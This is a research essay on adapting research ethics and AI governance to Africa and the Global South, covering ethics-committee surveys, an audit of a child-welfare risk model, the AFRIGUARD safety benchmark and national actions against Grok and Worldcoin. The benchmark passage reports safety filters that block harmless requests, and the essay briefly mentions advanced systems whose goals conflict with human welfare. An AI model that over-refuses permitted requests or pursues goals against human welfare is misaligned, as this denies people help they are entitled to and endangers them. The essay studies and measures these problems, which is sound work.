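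De Vries sees that redefining autonomy would not solve the problem. The word no longer means anything if it covers a decision that other people make for an adult woman. The interview study *South African traditional values and beliefs regarding informed consent* (2021) proposes ethical pluralism instead, in which committees draw on more than one moral tradition. That would let committees consider the family's view, but they would still need a rule for cases where the traditions conflict.

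### Shared values and convenient customs

The main reply is that cultures share basic values but express them differently. *Glocalization of bioethics* (2022) borrows an example from the philosopher James Rachels, who compared a people that ate their dead with one that buried them. Each was horrified by the other's practice, but both were trying to honour the dead. On this view, a family meeting before consent is another way of showing respect for persons, so committees can adapt the consent procedure without negotiating over the value.

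*Ethical universality in medicine* (2026) adds that a doctor's duties do not change with the patient's background. A patient may ask her brother to decide for her, but the doctor still has to be truthful with her and obtain consent. UNESCO's 2005 declaration, which member states from every region adopted, likewise does not let a community leader's agreement replace the individual's. Disagreement about ethics does little to show that no universal standard exists. *Toward a Global Bioethics* (2025) quotes the bioethicist Ruth Macklin describing people who reject relativism even though nobody has yet agreed on a complete set of universal norms.

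Governments and foreign sponsors can also misuse appeals to local values for their own benefit. In the 1990s, the economist Amartya Sen objected to governments that invoked "Asian values" against demands for civil liberties, since Asian traditions contain arguments for freedom as well as for obedience. De Vries cites research showing that drug companies look for countries where patients take few other medicines and ethical conditions are more favourable. A rule that let a chief consent for his village would make recruitment much easier for such a company. Angell made the same objection to replacing the "best" treatment with the "local" one in the AZT trials.

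Some of De Vries's own interviews support this reply. A Chinese student said she had come to Europe because doctors she knew ran trials without consent or review, and she wanted to set up committees at home. She saw the imported rule as a protection that her own institutions had failed to provide.

The reply works less well as a defence of the syllabus. Even if everyone values respect for persons, that does not explain why a student from a country with an HIV epidemic should spend a term on assisted reproduction. In *Living apart together*, Rennie and Mupenda (2008) complained that perhaps 90% of bioethics discussion dealt with issues affecting 10% of the world's people. They also warned against assuming that poor countries never face the problems of rich ones. Indian hospitals that treat foreign patients already had to decide when to end life support and how to define death for organ transplants.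 Such questions arise even in parts of the poorest countries, and they will become more common as health care improves. A syllabus that covered only today's most common problems would therefore become outdated.

### Rules and courses written in Africa

Localization has sometimes produced stricter rules than the imported ones. Foreign researchers have for generations often studied the San, the indigenous hunter-gatherer peoples of southern Africa. In 2010 an international team published genetic data from four San men in Namibia. The team had sought each man's consent, but San leaders protested that nobody had consulted them and that the paper contained details they considered private and insulting.

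In 2017 San organisations in South Africa issued their own code of research ethics, with support from an EU-funded project. Its five headings are respect, honesty, justice and fairness, care, and process. Researchers must submit their plans to the San for approval, in addition to getting each participant's consent. They must also explain the plans in plain language, report back on the results, and offer something in return, such as jobs or training. The code is not law, but the San can refuse to work with anyone who ignores it, and ethics committees can make their approval conditional on following it.

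Genetic research also needs group protection because a blood sample contains information about relatives and ethnic groups who never consented. Researchers may use a stored sample years later for a purpose that nobody could have explained to the donor when it was collected. Human Heredity and Health in Africa, a research consortium that NIH and the Wellcome Trust funded from 2012, wrote its own guidance on consent, stored samples and shared data. Its framework calls for research that respects African values, benefits African people and gives African scientists an active intellectual role. The consortium also gave these scientists time to analyse their own data before outsiders could use it. Foreign funders also paid for this guidance, so their money does not always bring a foreign agenda.

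Training courses have changed in the same direction. According to Essack and colleagues, the University of Cape Town's master's degree covers African intellectual histories and teaches students to challenge the economic and political arrangements behind unequal research. NIH, which funds the degree, has the kind of power that students learn to criticise. Staff and graduates of the KwaZulu-Natal programme found that no African-authored textbook on research ethics existed, so they published one that is free to read.

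Zimbabwe's new programme began in 2024, partly in response to unethical research in the country, so its founders wanted more oversight. It includes a module on global principles in local culture, and some of its teachers are graduates of earlier Fogarty programmes. De Vries described the return of Western-trained graduates as how a foreign gospel spreads. In Zimbabwe, their return has also given local people the authority to change the syllabus.

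### What African governments put first

Judging whether AI safety training fits local priorities requires knowing those priorities, which Iluobe and Selvan tried to identify for African governments. They read every document in their collection in full and graded how prominent economic development and safety were. They also sorted governments by how their leaders talk about AI. "Development champions" present AI mainly as a source of growth, "governance advocates" stress regulation and responsible use, and "strategic balancers" do some of both.

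Like the strategies, every government's speeches and statements emphasized development heavily, except Morocco's, which scored medium rather than high. Nigeria connects AI with its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be a hub for the continent. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said this year, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

Grades for safety varied much more, and a country's strategy and its leaders' speeches did not always match.

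| Government | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements | How leaders talk about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya | Medium to high | Medium to high | Governance advocate |
| African Union | Medium to high | Medium to high | Governance advocate |
| Ghana | Medium to high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
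| Rwanda | Medium to high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ethiopia | Medium to high | Low | Development champion |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium to high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development champion |

Four of the nine countries in the table scored lower on safety in speeches than in their strategies, and only South Africa scored higher. This may be because officials write strategies partly for international readers, while leaders speak to voters and investors. A training sponsor can therefore form quite different impressions of a government's priorities depending on whether it reads the strategy or the speeches.

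Near-term risks dominated these documents, mainly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Structural risks seemed scarce partly because of how Iluobe and Selvan sorted the topics. They counted Kenya's worries about data colonialism and the power of platforms as near-term, although these are close to the concentration of power, which they call structural. African governments may pay more attention to structural risk than the grades suggest, but describe it in terms that the AI safety literature does not use.

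The method has other limits. The 35 documents cover ten countries and the African Union, about three each, so one unusual speech can change a country's grade. Iluobe and Selvan left out some material because of language and included only occasions where AI was the main subject. They report no check on whether a second reader would have given the same grades. They also don't compare their results with other regions, and a finance minister in Europe might put growth first too.

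Governments' priorities may also differ from those of their citizens. For the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) surveyed native speakers and technologists in several African countries. Most were unsure or unaware of their country's AI strategy, and they said good translation tools for their languages were scarce. Their main complaint was about access, though the respondents were volunteers.

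One explanation for the neglect of AI safety is that countries need electricity and clinics first. Iluobe and Selvan think this explanation has some merit but is incomplete, because some harms have already arrived and technology companies help shape what governments regard as urgent. They also worry about lock-in. A country that postpones safety until it is richer may have fewer choices by then, because the suppliers, data centres and standards its government has already chosen will be expensive to replace.

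### The case for starting with systems already in use

Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, argues that AI safety debates have focused on speculative existential threats and played down harms that people already face. Developers have relied on the American bar exam to test AI, and she wants tests based on exams such as West Africa's school-leaving certificate.

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) provides the best evidence for this position. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems across the whole Global South in ten years, and no full audit of a deployed system from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

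One of their own audits examined a model that a Latin American government uses to rank children by their risk of having their rights violated, so that local offices know whom to visit. The model uses 280 facts about each child and family, and the data cover 3.9 million children. The developers had no direct measure of rights violations, so they trained the model to predict whether the state would place a child in a protection programme away from the family, because this was the outcome it could predict best. The model therefore ranks children higher if they resemble past cases and can miss those the agency has never noticed.

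The developers reported a score of 0.94, meaning that 94% of the time, the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later separated above a randomly chosen child who was not. A caseworker could easily misread this as 94% accuracy. At the threshold that triggers an alert, the model flagged 73% of the children who were separated.

Separation is rare, at about 3 children in 1,000, so most of the model's alerts would be false. If the published rates held for all 3.9 million children, about 11,700 would be separated, and the model would miss about 3,200 of them. It would raise alerts for the top 5%, or 195,000 children, and about 8,500 of those would be separated. Roughly 22 of every 23 alerts would therefore be for a child who was not separated. An unneeded visit may do little harm, and may even help, but the office has to find staff for all those visits.

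The audit also found that the model rated children who were citizens as high risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, probably because many migrants lack an identity number and hardly appear in the records. The institution that commissioned the audit received the report in March 2020 and never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard assume the system is still running.

This audit required ordinary statistics and knowledge of how a welfare office works. A ministry could teach both to its own staff, and the results would help children next year. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think a shortage of training is not the main obstacle, since people learn to evaluate once somebody requires evaluations and pays for them. They want development banks and charities to make independent, published evaluation a condition of their grants. Ethics committees had a similar history, because American funding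 rules gave them work.

Eticas, which published the paper and carried out the child-welfare audit, would probably benefit from such a condition. The paper is also a little unfair to the AI safety institutes when it describes them as concerned only with frontier models and dangers such as biological weapons, since their joint tests have covered fraud in Kiswahili. But the institutes tested general models, and none of them is responsible for checking how a welfare office uses one.

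### The case that advanced AI cannot wait

The opposing argument also comes from people concerned with the Global South, including the coordinator of Kenya's ILINA Program. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, define highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable work at or above human level. They expected the leading models to reach that level in five to ten years. AI has advanced quickly since then, so their concern looks less remote now.

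They argue that such systems would hurt poorer countries more because of weaknesses those countries already have. Many poor countries grew by offering cheap labour, first in factories and later in call centres. If AI does this work for less, companies can move the work back home, and the countries lose the advantage their development plans depend on. Wars are also more common in parts of the Global South, and foreign powers that now supply drones to armed groups could supply more capable weapons.

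Abungu and colleagues' most specific argument is about dictatorship. A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers and police to obey, and sometimes they refuse. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that check. Many countries have recent experience of military or one-party rule, and their courts, data-protection laws and civil society are often too weak to stop a government that buys such tools. Abungu and colleagues also fear large-scale manipulation, deeper cultural domination by the West and, at worst, mass death caused by systems whose goals conflict with human welfare.

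National rules would give limited protection, because people can reach foreign AI services through VPNs and the models usually run on computers abroad. Abungu and colleagues therefore want governments to act while companies are still developing the systems. They recommend expert study groups specifically on highly capable AI, policies that address it by name, and coalitions to press the leading companies and their governments.

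A welfare ministry can switch off its own model, but a small country's study group cannot change what a laboratory in California builds. Coalitions have more influence if they include countries whose markets or minerals the companies need. Even perfect audits of welfare software, though, would not protect a country from a new weapon or the collapse of its export jobs.

Part of the dispute can be resolved by dividing the work. Statisticians and procurement officers can check deployed systems, while diplomats and a few specialists follow advanced AI and negotiate with other governments. Stronger courts and data-protection offices would help with both. The conflict remains where a country has only a handful of trained people and a sponsor's course takes up their year. There, auditing systems already in use is probably the better place for most ministries to start, because their officials can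 act on what they find. Foreign ministries have a better case for starting with advanced AI, since no agency at home can regulate it alone. Rennie and Mupenda's warning applies here too, because a syllabus limited to present harms could soon be out of date.

### Safety tests in African languages

Some African researchers are already producing their own standards, partly from imported materials. In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), many of whom belong to the Masakhane network, built a set of safety tests in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

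They began with ten categories of harm, drawn from an existing American-led benchmark, the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and African work on AI policy. An AI model, Grok 3, then wrote about 500 realistic situations for each language's home countries, with two harmless and two harmful requests per situation, or about 2,000 requests per language. In one situation, swindlers in Goma, in eastern Congo, pose as the UN refugee agency. One harmless request is for the legal requirements to register a charity there, and one harmful request is for a fake fundraising email. Because both kinds of request share a setting, a model cannot pass by refusing everything that mentions refugees.

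Google's software translated the requests, and native speakers corrected them. Three speakers of each language, all living in the region, judged whether the situations were believable and labelled every request. On average, all three agreed about whether a request was safe 98.8% of the time. This figure overstates their initial agreement, because the organisers asked groups with low agreement to review their labels. Reviewers accepted nearly all the situations in most languages, but only about 85% of those for Wolof.

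The first task was to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Azime and colleagues scored the models from 0 to 100, deducting marks for missing harmful requests and for blocking harmless ones. Nearly half of the specialised safety filters, which screen requests before a chatbot answers, scored 53 or less in the African languages. Guessing would score about 50. The best openly available model, which developers had adapted to African languages, scored about 91.

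Naming the type of harm was much harder, and the best models scored only about 59. They did worst on systemic risks, such as sabotage of infrastructure, and on ethical risks, such as manipulation that may be legal. Of the ten categories, only ethical risk came solely from African policy work. A benchmark built only from the companies' policies might have omitted this category and so missed one of the models' clearest weaknesses.

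Azime and colleagues then examined how models answered. On safety, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 in English and 96.7 in the African languages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 76.0 in English and 32.2 in the African languages. Small open models are the easiest for a poor country to run and adapt, and the UN panel described using them as one of the affordable routes. A country that takes this route will need to fix the model's safety behaviour as well as its grammar.

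Some models also appeared safe because they could not write the language. When asked for something harmful, they produced garbled or irrelevant text. A test that counted only harmful answers would have rated them well, although they would also be useless to someone with an innocent medical question.

The researchers used their data to train a small filter that can run on modest computers and performed about as well as some filters thirty times its size. Training one multilingual chatbot on the data raised its score for recognising harmful requests in African languages from 75.5 to 86.8. Another model improved at some tasks and got worse at others.

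The tests are still only partly local. An American model generated the situations in English, and a Wolof speaker planning a fraud might phrase the request differently from a corrected translation. A second OpenAI model graded the answers, including those of GPT-5.6 Luna, although people checked a sample. The Lacuna Fund and Google's charitable arm funded the project, and the two lead researchers work in Germany. But African reviewers could reject situations and correct wording, and African policy work changed what counted as harm.

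Most African languages have nothing comparable. The readiness report rated how ready 58 of them are for safety testing, based on the amount of text online, the quality of machine translation, the number of speakers and whether a country where the language is spoken has an AI policy. It classed 15 as fully ready, 10 as mostly ready and 33 as emerging. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and the report classed nearly all the others as needing basic support first. African languages together make up less than 0.5% of one large collection of web text used to train models.

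Ranking languages this way makes sense for researchers with a small budget, who need enough text and enough reviewers to build a sound test. But speakers of the least-supported languages, whom models are likely to serve worst, will get tests last. AfriGuard departed from the ranking by including Wolof, which the report rates only as emerging. Reviewers rejected about one in seven of the Wolof situations, which shows how much more checking such languages need.

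## Rules on paper and rules in use

Even a rule that suits a country well protects nobody if no one applies it. Laws and committees are easy to count, but the count doesn't distinguish idle committees from active ones. Five tests do this better. Each is usually harder to pass than the one before it, and harder for an outsider to check.

1. A rule exists: a law, policy or guideline requires someone to review a study or an AI system.
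2. A body exists: a particular committee or office has the job of applying the rule.
3. The body has trained staff and a budget.
4. The body takes decisions: it meets, examines cases, and sometimes refuses them or asks for changes.
5. The decisions have consequences: researchers or agencies act differently, and those who ignore a decision face a penalty.

Anyone can look up a law, but checking whether researchers follow an approved consent procedure means visiting the clinic. The tests are ordered by difficulty, not time, so a body can pass a hard one and fail an easier one. For example, the University of Botswana's committee was reviewing 50 proposals a year in 2009, although it had no budget of its own and the country had no national guidelines.

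### National committees in Africa

In 2001 the World Health Organization's (WHO's) regional committee for Africa expressed concern that some health studies in the region had gone ahead without ethics review. WHO staff have since published two surveys of the region's countries. In 2003, 10 of the 28 countries that replied (36%) had no ethics committee, and 15% said that research proposals did not need ethical approval (Motari, Ota and Kirigia, 2015, *Readiness of ethics review systems for a changing public health landscape*). One existing committee never met (Kass, Hyder and colleagues, 2007, *The Structure and Function of Research Ethics Committees in Africa*).

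By 2012, about nine in ten of the countries that replied to a survey by Motari and colleagues had a national committee. The questionnaire went to 41 health ministries, leaving out the five Portuguese-speaking countries, and 33 replied. The abstract gives 30 countries with a committee, while the results section gives 31. The country-by-country list supports 31, with Chad and Equatorial Guinea as the exceptions, but percentages elsewhere in the paper fit totals of 30, 31 or 32. Motari and colleagues also write that law established 79% of the committees and that law or policy established 74%, which cannot both be right because the second category includes the first. These errors are too small to explain the rise since 2003, though some of the rise may reflect which countries replied each time.

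A more serious weakness is that senior health ministry officials filled in the forms, and two thirds of the respondents sat on a national ethics committee. Motari and colleagues also treat a committee's age as a sign of maturity, though they acknowledge that they did not test this. The oldest committee on their list, Zimbabwe's, dates from 1974, but Kass and colleagues report that it worked only intermittently until 1992.

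The Democratic Republic of Congo is a more doubtful case. Its ministry reported a committee dating from 2003, but Sambiéni (2018), in *Differences and structural weaknesses of institutional mechanisms for health research ethics*, describes a committee in Kinshasa that began work only in November 2013, a year after the survey. The paper does not clearly distinguish the national committee from the one at the university's school of public health, so the ministry may have meant a different committee. If it meant the same one, it reported a committee that had not yet started work.

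### Members, training and money

About a third of the national committees in the 2012 survey included an ethicist, while 94% had a doctor and 81% a lawyer. A committee can reason well about ethics without a professional ethicist, and three quarters sometimes brought in consultants. But only half required members to take any training.

The African Malaria Network Trust, a non-profit organisation planning its own training programme, sent surveyors to institutions across Africa to study their ethics committees. *Composition, training needs and independence of ethics review committees across Africa* (Nyika, Kilama and colleagues, 2009) reports the results for 31 committees. Of their 345 members, 132 had no training in research ethics and 48 had more than a week of it.

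In ten of the committees, every member came from the host institution. Such a committee may have to judge a study that a member's head of department wants to run. One person in the case study by Kass and colleagues said members were uneasy about objecting to a colleague's protocol, for fear of seeming unfriendly. Outside members do not entirely solve this. Another thought community members were reluctant to reject studies because studies bring jobs.

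Nyika and colleagues also asked what hindered the committees. Eleven of 30 reported pressure from researchers and three reported pressure from sponsors, but none of the 27 that answered the question about bias said its own members were biased. Chairs and administrators gave these answers, and few people would call their own committee biased.

Egypt's research ethics committees lacked money more than training. *Identifying structures, processes, resources and needs of research ethics committees in Egypt* (Sleem, El-Kamary and Silverman, 2010) reports replies from 12 of the 18 committees identified. Nearly three quarters of the members had some ethics training, though a half-day workshop was enough to count, and most of the committees met at least monthly. But no committee had a budget, and in eight of them the chair did administrative work.

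Some countries had a national ethics committee but did not require researchers to use it. Abou-Zeid, Afzal and Silverman (2009) received replies from 17 countries for *Capacity mapping of national ethics committees in the Eastern Mediterranean Region*. Fifteen had a national committee, and nine of those said that researchers could do medical studies without any ethics approval.

The surveys asked different questions, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

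| Survey | Committees | Who answered | Training | Money | Monitoring of approved studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motari and colleagues | About 31 national committees in Africa | Health ministry officials | Half required it | Half asked for dedicated funds | 77% reported some means of monitoring |
| Nyika and colleagues | 31 in 18 African countries | Chairs or administrators | 38% of members had none | 25 of 30 lacked resources | 23 of 29 called it a very important training need |
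| Sleem and colleagues | 12 in Egypt | Chairs or people they named | 27% of members had none | None had a budget | 10 of 11 could not monitor adequately |
| Abou-Zeid and colleagues | 15 national committees, from Tunisia to Pakistan | People reached through WHO country offices | 79% of members had no formal training | 5 of 15 had funding | 9 of 15 could not monitor adequately |
| Kass and colleagues | 12 in nine African countries | Former Johns Hopkins trainees | Six had none until a trainee came home | Three had no operating funds | Eight did no annual review |

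Ministry officials described monitoring more favourably than people who worked on the committees did. The wording of the questions explains part of the difference. Officials were asked whether a means of monitoring existed, while the Egyptian committees were asked whether they could monitor adequately.

### What happens after approval

Most of what can harm a participant happens after a committee approves the study. In the 2012 survey, 66% of national committees had a penalty for researchers who broke the rules, and a larger share had some means of monitoring. Every committee with penalties could suspend a study, and 71% of them could report it to national regulators. Motari and colleagues give no figures for how many visits committees made or how many studies they suspended.

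Sambiéni shows that a committee may know little about a study once it has approved it. The research team submitted the same study of unwanted pregnancy and abortion to committees in Burkina Faso, Gaza, Peru and Kinshasa. The Gaza committee replied within about two weeks, charged nothing and did not ask for the consent form. The Peru committee took two months and charged $450. Despite these differences, none of the four could check how the researchers treated participants after approval. Burkina Faso's rules allow inspection visits, but a regional health director there said that nobody had the money or the time to make them.

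In the team's own study, researchers in Burkina Faso insisted on meeting women who had had an unwanted pregnancy, and health workers "negotiated" with some of them to agree to an interview. Some of the women then told their own story as though it had happened to an acquaintance. In Kinshasa women talked readily, often hoping for practical help. All four committees had approved the research, but none could find out that some of the consent was not entirely free.

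Uganda's national regulators sent teams to inspect research sites. *Research site monitoring for compliance with ethics regulatory standards* (Ochieng, Ecuru and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the reports of 28 visits between 2007 and 2010, which covered 40 studies, many of them international collaborations. A team usually consisted of two experts in research ethics and an assistant, who read the files, interviewed staff, talked to participants and watched staff obtain consent.

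Seven of the 28 reports described studies that were still running after their approval had expired. Seven described research, or changes to a study, that had no approval. Ten described missing consent or inadequate records of it. Eight of the 21 studies that had to report serious adverse events, such as a death or an unexpected hospital stay, had not done so. Some of the faults were clerical, such as a missing page in a consent form, but two of the 40 studies had not obtained consent from their participants.

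The inspectors also found faults that the committees had allowed. In one trial, people who would not normally have needed hospital care stayed in hospital for more than a week without compensation for lost time. According to Ochieng and colleagues, committees had approved exactly those terms in many of the studies that looked after participants poorly in this way.

Four of Uganda's 14 accredited committees reported visiting the studies they had approved, and the national research council had records of such visits from only one. In the 2012 survey, Uganda had answered yes to every basic question, saying it had a national committee, a founding law, ethical standards and administrative support.

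Ochieng and colleagues conclude that site visits are effective and affordable. Their evidence shows that visits uncover faults, but not whether sites improved afterwards. They also do not explain how the regulators chose sites, so these rates cannot be assumed to hold for all Ugandan research. Monitoring can also become a formality, since committees that do it often accept minimal reporting, according to *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*.

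Monitoring is harder still when the study involves AI. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, a study of Tanzanian ethics committees, reports weak monitoring of AI health research after approval. Developers may retrain a system or update its data during a study, so the version in use may no longer be the one the committee approved.

### A recognition scheme in Asia

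Inspecting every study is expensive, so some committees in Asia inspect one another instead. The Strategic Initiative for Developing Capacity in Ethical Review (SIDCER), which WHO's tropical disease research programme helped fund, set standards for ethics committees in 2005. Committees can volunteer for a survey, and those that meet the standards receive formal recognition. A two-person office in Bangkok coordinates the surveys in Asia and the Pacific. It had recognised about 50 committees by 2010 and more than 200, in ten countries, by 2015.

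In *A ‘good’ ethical review* (2015), the anthropologist Rachel Douglas-Jones describes joining surveys of ethics committees as a trainee. Each committee first checks itself against a list of requirements. Then four to six volunteers, with up to ten local trainees, spend three days reading its case files and minutes, interviewing members and watching it review a protocol. Many of the volunteers sit on ethics committees themselves, and all have been through a survey. They come as unpaid guests, eat and go sightseeing with their hosts, and finish by suggesting improvements.

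Douglas-Jones calls this a second-order audit, because a committee checks researchers and the surveyors check the committee. She draws on the accounting scholar Michael Power, who warned that auditors can end up monitoring the systems for monitoring quality instead of the quality itself. The standards allow this to happen. Their mostly American drafting group included auditors and quality-assurance managers, and wrote without reference to any country's laws so that the standards could apply anywhere. The Bangkok staff also kept their training separate from moral philosophy, and did not count classes on moral dilemmas as teaching a skill.

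The surveys do give committees a reason to improve their offices and procedures. Douglas-Jones's *Making Room for Ethics* reports that a committee must have its own room to qualify for recognition, and loses recognition if it loses the room. Members can cite this rule when a hospital or university wants the space back. The room matters because a committee needs somewhere to keep confidential files, and because administrators seldom give space to work they think unimportant.

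It is not known whether recognised committees also make better decisions, because Douglas-Jones deliberately studied how review is organised rather than what committees decide. Surveyors watch a live meeting, so they see more than paperwork, although the committee will probably be on its best behaviour that day. They work in English and do not require a full translation of the files, so they depend on an interpreter for part of what they check. A direct test would give the same flawed protocol to recognised and unrecognised committees and count the faults each found.

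Whatever the answer, recognition also gives drug companies information about ethics committees. A company has no authority to audit a committee and otherwise sees little beyond its documents. Juntra Karbwang, a Thai researcher who helped to found SIDCER, also used the surveys to argue with colleagues at WHO in Geneva who assumed that other countries did not know how to review research. If the Geneva staff kept doing the reviewing, she said, "the power stays with them".

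### Whether participants are better protected

No study appears to have shown that training ethics committee members makes research participants in poorer countries safer. Kass and colleagues write that, without monitoring the studies themselves, it is impossible to know how a committee's quality affects the research it approves.

Their own evidence shows that training changed procedures. Returning trainees wrote standard operating procedures for five of the 12 committees. Two committees began annual reviews of approved studies after a trainee came home, and two others began to require review of every protocol. With these changes, committees review more studies, and review some more than once. But the trainees were describing their own achievements, and some also reported that a few committees tended to "rubber stamp" studies to secure foreign funding.

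Inspections like Uganda's could help fill the gap. Inspectors could use the same checklist at sites under several committees, train half the committees, and return two years later. If consent records improved and expired approvals became rarer only at sites under the trained committees, training would be the likely reason. This study would cost more than a questionnaire, but inspectors already know how to do the inspections.

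Rich countries lack this evidence too, and their committees also have faults. Kass and colleagues cite an American study that reported serious concerns about the quality of 14% of the reviews it covered. Another found that American committees concentrated on consent documents and spent less time on whether participation was voluntary, how researchers selected participants and how much risk participants faced. Many studies have also found that committees reach different conclusions about the same protocol. In Britain, *Ethical committee frameworks and processes used to evaluate humanities research require reform* describes wide differences in expertise and practice between university committees, which lead to inconsistent approvals.

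Two careful committees can reasonably disagree over a hard case. The attention to consent forms is more worrying for a training programme, because a trainee who watches an American committee may learn its habits along with its principles. A committee can easily check and correct a form in a meeting, but it cannot learn from the form whether a nurse pressured the woman who signed it, as may have happened in Burkina Faso.

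### AI rules in 135 countries

Governments have drafted rules for a new technology with UN help before. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty agreed in 2000, deals mainly with genetically modified organisms that cross borders. The UN Environment Programme, with money from the Global Environment Facility, then helped more than a hundred countries draft national biosafety frameworks. Each framework was meant to include a policy, regulations, a way to decide on applications, and provisions for enforcement and public participation. A framework with these parts meets most of the five tests on paper. But a draft is only a plan for a regulator, so the number of drafts does not show how many countries have since refused an application or inspected a field.

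*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to separate rules from practice in AI. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa published it, mainly with Canadian and British government money. Researchers in 135 countries and territories looked for public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025 on 17 policy topics, such as children's rights, impact assessments and public procurement. For each topic, they recorded whether the government had a framework (a law, strategy, guideline or even a draft) and whether it had done anything to carry the framework out. Other researchers then reviewed the evidence.

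Of the 135 governments, 128 had made some commitment. Across all pairings of country and topic, 42% had a framework, and 55% of those frameworks showed some sign of implementation. Together, these figures imply that about 23% of pairings had a framework with any evidence of use.

Governments in the Global South had frameworks on an average of 4.7 topics, up from 2.5 in the first edition, published in 2024. There was evidence of implementation for 45% of these frameworks, or about two topics per country. The share of frameworks that were binding was 22%, or about one topic per country, compared with 58% in the Global North.

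Even these figures are generous, because Adams and colleagues count training courses and workshops as implementation. These were the most common activity, held in 70 countries. Only 28 countries had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation, although another chapter of the report gives 29 and 25. A country that has run a workshop has begun to train its officials, but it may not have examined any AI systems, let alone refused to approve one.

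Other features of the method make governments look less active than they are. The researchers could count only what was public, so a ministry that checks systems without publishing anything would appear to do nothing. Peru and Colombia also had little time to show results from their new rules. Peru issued a binding decree covering 13 of the topics on 9 September 2025, and Colombia issued a directive on disclosing government algorithms on 30 September, the last day the index covers.

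The overall scores, from 0 to 100, are a poor guide to the gap between rules and practice. They average 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South, but only 60% of a score comes from AI policy, with 10% from civil society's involvement and 30% from wider conditions such as the rule of law and cybersecurity. Nigeria and New Zealand both score about 46, but Nigeria scores 51 for AI policy and New Zealand 30. New Zealand makes up the difference with a score of 84 for wider conditions, twice Nigeria's. Kosovo scores zero for AI policy but 18.6 overall.

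A few governments have moved further along the five tests. Brazil has a strategy that covers how public bodies should buy AI, and five of its agencies built an online platform to help with these purchases. Only 15 of the 135 countries had both a procurement framework and a related government initiative. Procurement is a good place to look for decisions with consequences, because an agency can refuse to pay.

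### The gap in richer countries

Richer countries also leave many of their rules unused. The index's figures imply that roughly two thirds of frameworks in the Global North show some sign of implementation, so about a third show none. Much of the North's lead in binding rules comes from one law, the EU's AI Act. It accounts for 51 of the 76 cases in which a topic newly gained binding rules since the first edition, with the researchers counting it separately for each of the 21 member states they assessed.

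The OECD figures that Boechat reports from the UN panel cover the public sector, where a government has the most control. There, 83% of members have a body responsible for AI and 39% require a risk assessment before deployment, so at least 44% have the body without the requirement. Even where an assessment is required, agencies may not carry it out, or ever cancel a system because of it.

Adams and colleagues also found credible evidence that 35 governments had used AI in ways the researchers class as an unacceptable risk. More than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places. The 35 include France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, all among the seven highest scorers. A free press and active campaigners make misuse easier to discover, so the list probably misses cases in more secretive countries. Still, extensive rules did not prevent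 misuse in these four high-scoring countries. The cases also have little effect on the scores, since the largest penalty is 10%.

People cannot challenge a government's use of AI if they do not know about it, and only 18% of countries have frameworks that require governments to disclose the systems they use. The Netherlands has gone further than most, with a public register of government algorithms and a procedure for assessing their effects on people's rights. In a poorer country, a register would also give the review office a list of cases to examine and let outsiders see which systems the office had never looked at.

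## Where AI differs from research ethics

A register of government algorithms helps only if the review office can refuse or change an algorithm on it. The office usually has less of this power over models that companies build abroad than an ethics committee has over a local trial. This and several other differences limit how far research ethics can guide AI programmes, though most are differences of degree.

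### What a country can refuse when companies build the models abroad

In January 2026 three Southeast Asian governments moved to block Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's US company xAI, after users made sexualised images of real women and children with it. Indonesian officials found that Grok lacked effective safeguards against this, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026), and blocked it on 10 January. Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* explains that these governments could move quickly because they had already used their laws to block pornography, gambling and illegal sales. They did not need an AI statute or access to the model.

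Indonesia restored the service on 1 February, after the social media platform X, which includes Grok, promised in writing to obey Indonesian law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access*. The value of this promise depends on how well the ministry can check compliance. A training programme could teach staff to retest the image tool with requests in Indonesian after each update, which someone has to do.

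Brazil has gone a step further and interfered with how a company trains its models. In July 2024 its data protection authority, ANPD, suspended Meta's use of Brazilians' personal data for AI training (Future of Privacy Forum, *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*). ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify Facebook and Instagram users and tell them how to object (Digital Policy Alert, *Announced suspension of preventive measures and approval of compliance plan*). Meta could then resume training, so the authority won better notice and a right to opt out, but not a lasting ban. In 2026 ANPD examined whether Grok had broken the same data protection law and called for an impact assessment of its image generation (ANPD 2026; IAPP, *The Grok case in Brazil*).

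Kenya's courts went furthest on data. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, scanned Kenyans' eyes in return for tokens worth about $50. The government halted the scanning in August 2023. In May 2025 the High Court ruled the collection unconstitutional because the company had skipped a required impact assessment and had used money to obtain consent (ITWeb Africa, *Kenya deletes Sam Altman’s Worldcoin biometric data*). An ethics committee would have raised the same objection to the payment. *Worldcoin deletes data collected from Kenyans* (Kinyanjui, 2026) reports that the data regulator confirmed the deletion of the scans in January 2026, almost two and a half years after the halt.

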